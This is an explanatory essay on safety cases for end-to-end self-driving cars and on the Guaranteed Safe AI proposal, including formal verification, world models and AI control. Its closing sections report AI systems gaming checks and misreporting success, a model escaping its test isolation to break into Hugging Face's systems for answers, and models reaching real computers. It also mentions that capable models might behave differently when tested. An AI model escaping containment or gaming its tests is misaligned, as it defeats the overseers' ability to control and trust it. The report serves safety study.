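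AMLAS starts from a requirement that engineers have already assigned to the learned component. In a modular car, that requirement might be to report stationary vehicles by the time they are 40 metres away. In an end-to-end car, the learned component does all the driving, so its requirement is the whole safety claim, and AMLAS gives engineers no way to divide it.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. The American safety organisation UL first published the standard in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address, but prescribes no architecture and no pass mark. A company could make a safety case for an end-to-end driver under UL 4600 if it found adequate evidence for each item.

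### The UN regulation and British law

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two texts because two treaties govern international vehicle rules. One of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member should start a process to incorporate such a regulation, but can decline if it gives its reasons. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

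UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

Neither text favours an architecture. Sidley describes the January draft of the global regulation as built around the safety case, without numerical performance requirements or mandated technology. One of the draft's general requirements is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Siddartha Khastgir, who worked on the rules, calls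 the adopted version "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

Some of the duties are easier to meet with explicit structure, though. Manufacturers have to record safety data, and investigate and report incidents. An amendment proposed in June would also require them to describe how the car responds to failures, for example through redundancy or diverse systems (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). How strictly authorities will apply these duties is uncertain. In September, British officials pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision. The guidance meant to help authorities interpret the rules is due for a vote in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)).

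Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also leaves the choice of architecture open. Under Part 1, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally" in the intended places and circumstances. The Act defines the self-driving feature only as a combination of mechanical or electronic operations, which could be a set of rules or a single network.

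In June 2026 the government proposed more detailed principles in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Cars would be judged by their behaviour, such as how they anticipate hazards, against the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The government left out explainability because it thinks other parts of the framework should deal with it. It also rejected a numerical target, partly because British trials will be too small to show whether a car has met one. Parliament should receive the final principles in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

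Judging a car by its behaviour suits companies that build end-to-end systems, because an examiner can watch the car drive without knowing how its software works. But an examiner who watches a car respond well to a thousand hazards learns little about a failure that happens once in a million. British approval will therefore depend heavily on the safety case that the UN regulation requires.

### One claim, three arguments

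Suppose a company claims that its car, travelling at up to 50 km/h, does not hit a stopped vehicle ahead. The company assumes that the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 4 m/s² or more, even on a wet road. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car travels 6.9 metres while reacting and 24.1 metres while braking, so it needs 31 metres to stop.

In the modular version, perception must report the stopped vehicle before the car is within 40 metres of it, and must place it within 2 metres of its true position. A rule then applies full braking once the reported gap falls to the stopping distance plus 4 metres, which is 35 metres at this speed. If perception overestimates the gap by the full 2 metres, the car starts to brake at 33 metres and stops 2 metres short of the vehicle. Engineers can prove this works at every speed up to 50 km/h, as long as the report and the braking values are correct.

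Engineers can't prove that the perception network will report a stopped vehicle. To claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, they need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, by the rule of three. They can use recordings, because the images on the approach don't depend on what the planner would do later. When they update the network, they can test the new version on the same recordings, but they also need fresh ones to make sure it hasn't just been tuned to the old set.

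The end-to-end version has no separate report to test, so engineers have to let the network drive towards stopped vehicles, on a track, on the road or in a simulator, and count how often it fails to stop. They need the same 30,000 successes, but each has to come from closed-loop evaluation, and every new version of the network needs a new set. If most of the encounters are simulated, the argument also depends on the simulator's images and traffic being realistic enough to cause the same failures as a real road.

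The third version keeps the end-to-end network and adds a check with its own distance sensor. The check applies the modular car's braking rule and overrides the network if the network hasn't braked in time. The car hits the stopped vehicle only if the brakes fail or if both the network and the check fail. The table shows what supports each step.

| What has to be true | Modular | End-to-end | End-to-end with check |
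|---|---|---|---|
| The system detects the stopped vehicle in time | Statistics | Statistics, for detection and braking together | Statistics, for the network and the check separately |
| Once it has detected the vehicle, it brakes early enough | Proof | Part of the step above | Proof, for the check only |
| The brakes work as specified | Statistics | Statistics | Statistics |
| The road has enough grip | Assumption | Assumption | Assumption |
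| The tests resemble real encounters | Assumption | Assumption | Assumption |
| The network and the check rarely fail together | Not needed | Not needed | Assumption, which tests can partly support |

All three versions share a defeater. A van ahead may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stopped car 20 metres away. On a wet road, even a car that reacts perfectly would hit the stopped car at about 34 km/h. The engineers have to make the car keep a longer gap behind vans, or limit the claim to stopped vehicles visible from 40 metres. For the modular car and the check, they can find this problem on paper by comparing the 20 metres available with the 31 the car needs, but for the end-to-end car they would have to think of the scenario and test it, or wait for it to turn up.

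The safety case also needs to claim that the check doesn't brake hard for no reason. A company can make a check look very reliable at detecting obstacles by letting it brake for shadows, so the safety case has to report both how often the check misses obstacles and how often it brakes hard when it shouldn't.

### How much does a second channel add?

Suppose the network and the check each fail once in 10,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same encounter with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million. Redundancy is attractive because demonstrating that rate directly would take 300 million encounters without a failure, while demonstrating one in 10,000 for each channel takes only 30,000.

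As with the two sensing systems that Mobileye proposed, failures with a common cause undermine this calculation. If they make up a tenth of each channel's failures, both channels fail together about once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times as often as if they were independent. More generally, if each channel fails with probability *p* and a share β of its failures has a common cause, both fail with probability

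β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*².

With *p* at one in 10,000, this gives the following rates.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million encounters |
| 0.01% | Once in 50 million |
| 1% | Once in about 1 million |
| 10% | Once in about 100,000 |

The joint failure rate doubles if even one failure in 10,000 has a common cause. Once 10% of failures do, reducing the others hardly helps, because nearly all the risk of joint failure comes from the common causes.

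Shared training data is a common cause of failure that is harder to notice than a shared camera. Two networks with different designs may both miss an overturned lorry if neither has trained on one, even if one uses a camera and the other lidar. Designers can also give two sensors the same weakness. Many car radars filter out stationary objects, because otherwise bridges and signs would trigger the brakes, so a check that relied on such a radar could miss the stopped vehicles it was meant to detect.

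Using separate development teams doesn't guarantee that programs will fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran each on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict, partly because different programmers made similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs. These programs were hand-coded, so shared failures aren't limited to learned components.

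ISO 26262 allows engineers to meet a level D requirement with two channels built to level B, but only if they show that the channels are sufficiently independent. When one channel is a learned network and the other an engineered check, this is hard to show by driving. To be 95% confident that the check also fails in less than 1% of the network's failures, engineers need about 300 network failures in which the check worked every time. If the network fails once in 10,000 encounters, collecting that many failures takes about three million encounters, as many as testing the two channels together for a joint failure rate below one in a million.

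Engineers save effort only if they can find network failures faster than by driving, for example by searching a simulator, and then test the check on each one. The failures they find also have to resemble those on real roads. Otherwise, confidence that the check fails independently of the network has to come from the design, for example from sensors that work on different physical principles and a check with no learned parts.

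### Can an end-to-end driver have an adequate safety case?

Koopman has long doubted that testing alone can support a safety case. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Wagner warned that people may be unable to review what a network has learned, and so may not know whether it passed its tests for the right reasons. They recommended pairing such a network with a simpler monitor that engineers can build to the strictest level of ISO 26262. They object more to an end-to-end driver without a monitor than to end-to-end driving itself.

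Mobileye's founders also argue that a network trained to imitate people can't reliably distinguish behaviour that is common but wrong, such as rolling through a stop sign, from behaviour that is rare but right. Reinforcement learning weakens this objection because the reward can penalize a common mistake, but someone has to write the reward correctly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a stronger argument against relying on simulation in the 2017 paper that introduced RSS. They imagine a simulator that correctly predicts how often one driving policy crashes. The engineers then replace that policy with one that very occasionally does something strange. If the simulator doesn't reproduce what follows from the strange action, its prediction for the new policy is wrong, and the engineers couldn't have learned this from its accuracy on the old one. The Delft drone team had this kind of problem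 in practice. Their simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates badly.

Wayve and other end-to-end companies put more weight on how the car performs. Wayve tests its driving model on dangerous variations of real scenes, using networks that generate realistic driving video. The volume of testing is no longer a serious obstacle. At ten seconds each, 300 million encounters amount to about 95 years of driving, which the self-play simulator GIGAFLOW could cover in under three hours. But GIGAFLOW doesn't produce the camera images that an end-to-end model needs.

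Supporters of this approach can also point out that the modular argument relies on statistics for the parts most likely to fail. In the worked example, the proof covers the decision to brake, but the car is much more likely to miss the stopped vehicle than to detect it and fail to brake. The planner likewise caused few of the robot TiPToP's failures. If an end-to-end network detects vehicles better because it uses information that an object list leaves out, a car that runs it could be safer than a modular car with a neater safety case.

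Near misses also provide evidence about outcomes, and they are much more common than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a European Commission paper that tested near-miss indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tracking such indicators could reveal a dangerous software update within weeks. But the link between close following and crashes comes from data on human drivers, and a network might keep excellent distances and still fail to recognize an overturned lorry.

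Outcome evidence can therefore be enough for common harms if the company has driven enough miles with the same software. It is weakest for rare disasters and new releases, where a simple check helps most. None of the arguments for end-to-end driving justifies leaving out such a check, unless the check's false alarms cause more harm than it prevents.

Regulators have started to disagree about how to regulate learned systems. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, because people have limited insight into these systems' decisions and may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its root cause after an accident. The same month, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through companies' processes for managing data, training and changes, which would avoid special AI tests and new approvals for each model update.

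The working group that will revise the rules holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its proposals are due by January 2029 and must be technology neutral. A rule that every car must produce an object list would be difficult to reconcile with that condition. The group could instead require every manufacturer to reproduce a crash and identify its cause. This rule would apply to all architectures, but companies with end-to-end systems would probably find it the hardest to meet.

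## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to extend explicit structure to general-purpose systems

A driverless car has one job, so engineers can list some of the worst things it could do and build a check against them. A general-purpose AI system might do jobs as different as writing software and proposing drugs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that the most powerful systems should still come with a mathematical guarantee against harm. Critics reply that nobody can describe people and the physical world well enough for such a guarantee to mean much. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, which removes one obstacle, but the critics' main concern was the difficulty of describing the world.

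### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

One of the paper's examples is a system that designs DNA sequences. The specification would forbid sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The system would have to show that each sequence's risk stays below a set limit.

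Without a world model, engineers can only prove things about inputs and outputs. The ACAS Xu proofs were of this kind, and they didn't rule out collisions over a whole flight.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: unstated assumptions in the training data; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics; 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
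| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests; 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 6: sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: a known bound on what remains unchecked; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

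Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modeling a sensor exactly and the people around it much more loosely.

The argument for this effort is that tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. The paper cites bridge building as a precedent for doing better. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

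### What an uncertain model does to the guarantee

The guarantee has to allow for the world model sometimes being wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and engineers have proved that the system is safe for *n* steps according to the model, then the system is safe in reality for those *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes one decision a second during an eight-hour shift, or 28,800 decisions. With ε at one in 100,000, the guarantee for the whole shift is 75%. To guarantee 99.9%, the engineers need ε below about one in 29 million. If they rely on observation alone, then by the rule of three they need 86 million steps without a modelling error, which is 3,000 shifts. They would need the same 3,000 shifts to show by direct testing that the robot fails in fewer than one shift in 1,000.

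So a proof doesn't save any testing if the only evidence for the model is that it hasn't been wrong yet. A proof helps if engineers have other reasons to trust the model, such as well-tested physics. They can also reuse the model when they update the robot's software, whereas direct tests of the old software provide little evidence about the new version. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall once people have built good models and specifications, because developers can reuse them for each new AI system.

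People are the hardest thing to model. The paper suggests that the model should allow a range of behaviour for each person and the verifier should check all of it. For the warehouse robot, engineers could assume that a worker may walk in any direction at up to 2.5 metres per second. The robot might be overcautious, but the proof wouldn't depend on predicting anyone's route. The method is much less useful for a chatbot. If the model allows every possible reaction to a sentence, almost any sentence could lead to harm, so the verifier would reject nearly everything.

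### A strong proposer and a small checker

The proposal's main attraction is that nobody has to trust or understand the AI that does the difficult work. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm an answer of 89 and 97 by multiplying them. Similarly, an AI could search for a design and a proof that the design is safe, and a simple program could check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. People would then need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof.

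The AI can also propose something shorter than a full proof. For example, to show that a controller keeps a power grid stable, it could look for a formula that assigns a nonnegative number to every state of the grid. If the number falls by at least a fixed amount at each step whenever the grid is outside its safe range, the grid must eventually return to that range. The formula can itself be a neural network. Finding one may take a huge search, but checking it usually takes much less computation.

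In operation, a monitor would compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to a trusted backup when they diverged, as in the Simplex architecture.

In a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software components held up under sustained attack by expert testers on several systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the proofs took a lot of skilled labour, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system.

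### How Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changed course

ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, is spending £59 million to develop these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. It set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

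In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team dedicated to training AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went to tools for modelling and proof instead. ARIA later made cybersecurity the main application and dropped a second round of funding for projects that control physical systems.

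Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI. One candidate project is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires but now often use the internet.

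The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in mid-2026 ARIA was still building and testing its tools. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains work. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA doesn't report any general-purpose AI operating under the kind of guarantee it originally hoped to demonstrate.

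### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the world. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars came with proofs that certain bugs would not make it fail. Those proofs didn't cover the landing itself, or a faulty transistor in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

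Dickson also thinks that the most worrying dangers are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations available in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and Google researchers took years to map about a millionth of one human brain.

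Some harms are also hard to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and it isn't clear whether a rule against misinformation should forbid this use. Finally, a customer who receives a DNA synthesis machine with a proof of its safety can check the proof, but can't easily check that the machine matches the one the proof describes.

### The proponents' replies

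One commenter on the essay called the virus example a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Engineers could specify that guarantee today. But their larger example requires a bound on the risk of any sequence, including new ones, and Dickson's criticism of that requirement is fair.

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also pointed out that physicists already have a formal theory that covers everyday phenomena. That theory is little help with a virus, since nobody can calculate the behaviour of a human body from particle physics.

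Another commenter pointed out that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but not a proof that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because that would need a description of every system the program might affect. Omohundro answered that the aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. This goal is more achievable because engineers have to describe only the server they want to protect, but the guarantee doesn't cover anything the AI does elsewhere. ARIA's programme has also moved in this direction.

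Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint about world models. They argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false. They also argue that if AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try.

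There is also a commercial objection. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, welcomes verified software but thinks that using AI only to build it, instead of developing generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests a legal remedy in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Governments would ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as they ban the sale of drugs without them.

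### Proofs have become cheap

Dickson accepted that AI would help prove theorems, and it has. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that needed fixing.

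The result is 43.1 million lines long and would take about four years to read at one line per second, eight hours a day. Nobody has to read it all, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checked every logical step, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues). This is a large-scale example of pairing a strong proposer with a small checker. In another example, from September, Anthropic's Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026).

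Smaller proofs now cost very little. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports proofs of all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, at an average of $4.72 each.

People still have to check that the computer proved the right statement. An agent could prove a slightly different theorem or add an assumption, and Lean would accept the file. Lwin's system therefore compares each statement with the original and lists the assumptions behind the proof. This is manageable in mathematics because mathematicians agreed long ago on what a finite simple group is, and the theorem makes no claims about physical objects.

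### Specifications have not

In software, the statement to prove is wrong much more often. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a test of whether AI can write programs and prove them correct. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. Where the specification was sound, the agents succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. On this test, current AI is better at meeting specifications than the human experts were at writing them.

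*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives examples from security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One encryption component worked for only one of its possible settings, but it passed the proof because nobody had specified the property it lacked. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that a proof can't close. The requirement gap is between what people want and what they wrote down, and the model gap is between the assumed environment and the real one. In an example of the requirement gap, an AI made a data store six times faster by recalculating the test's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a data store has to store whatever its users supply, because that seemed too obvious.

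Both gaps can close if the task is narrow enough. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers should output (*x* + *y*) mod 256, so 200 and 100 should give 44. That formula is the entire requirement, and there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs to check. But if the buyer also cares whether the chip overheats, engineers need another requirement and a model of how the chip heats up.

AI can help people find out what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers, so that people can choose between them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes early tools that similarly check likely misunderstandings with users. People still have to make the choices, and they often discover a preference only after seeing a result. A manager may not realize that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid one. Adding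 AI reviewers doesn't solve this if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

Large verified programs are also still hard to produce. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 multi-module software projects, finds that AI agents are good at individual proofs but struggle to organize a whole project. Better models seem likely to overcome that weakness, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect that a better prover will discover an unstated requirement.

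### Reading code that machines write

An AI can also write a policy as ordinary code, so the finished machine needs no neural network for that part of the job. In 2022, Google researchers had a language model write short Python programs that controlled a robot by calling existing functions for finding and moving objects. GPT-6 Astra went further by writing much of its own software for playing NetHack.

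Researchers can also extract code from a network that has learned a task. In his talk, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method produced Python code for the same algorithm, and a verification tool proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example.

The method probably won't work for every skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognizes the physicist's mother. A robot with a readable policy would therefore still need a trained network to recognize people.

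A second difficulty, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, is that a good policy can be far more complicated than the world it acts in. For example, a program that plays chess well is much longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page. Checking each proposed action against a model of the world may therefore be easier than understanding the policy that proposed it.

Whether people can audit code that machines produce in bulk depends on whether it comes with a specification. Suppose AI agents write a million lines of code in a month, and a careful auditor reads 200 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take 5,000 hours, so nobody will read most of it, even if it is readable. If the agents also prove that the code meets a 10,000-line specification, the auditor can read the specification in 50 hours and leave a proof checker to confirm that the code meets it. Ammann also argues that people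 will need to concentrate on specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to show them hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

AI can also write the specification, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI translates ordinary language into a formal language, the result usually follows the formal language's rules but often gets the meaning wrong. An auditor who skims a specification because it looks correct could easily miss the error.

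### How safety cases for frontier models argue today

Published safety cases for the most advanced language models barely use proofs about the models. Developers mainly argue that a model failed tests of dangerous abilities, that monitoring and restricted access would prevent serious harm, or that the model's behaviour in tests shows no sign of harmful aims. In its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic combined evidence about the model's behaviour, its limited abilities and the company's safeguards, and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. An assessor can weigh such evidence but can't derive from it a sound upper bound on the probability of harm.

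The software around a model is easier to verify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems and that access controls limit which files it can read or change. Engineers can state these properties precisely without defining harm. Checks on an agent's individual actions are already in commercial use, but their guarantees cover only one step or a few, according to the survey of 38 studies. In one of those studies, blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to a safely completed task.

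Krentsel and colleagues describe two security failures that show how much verified containment could have helped. In one, in July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw in the software meant to isolate it. It reached the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Trying to prove that the isolation software blocks every unauthorized connection might have exposed the flaw beforehand.

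In the other failure, Anthropic's Claude models reached real computers at three organisations in three of 141,006 test runs. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment. A proof about the correctly configured environment would have been valid but would not have applied to the one in use, so engineers would also have had to check the actual network before starting the test.
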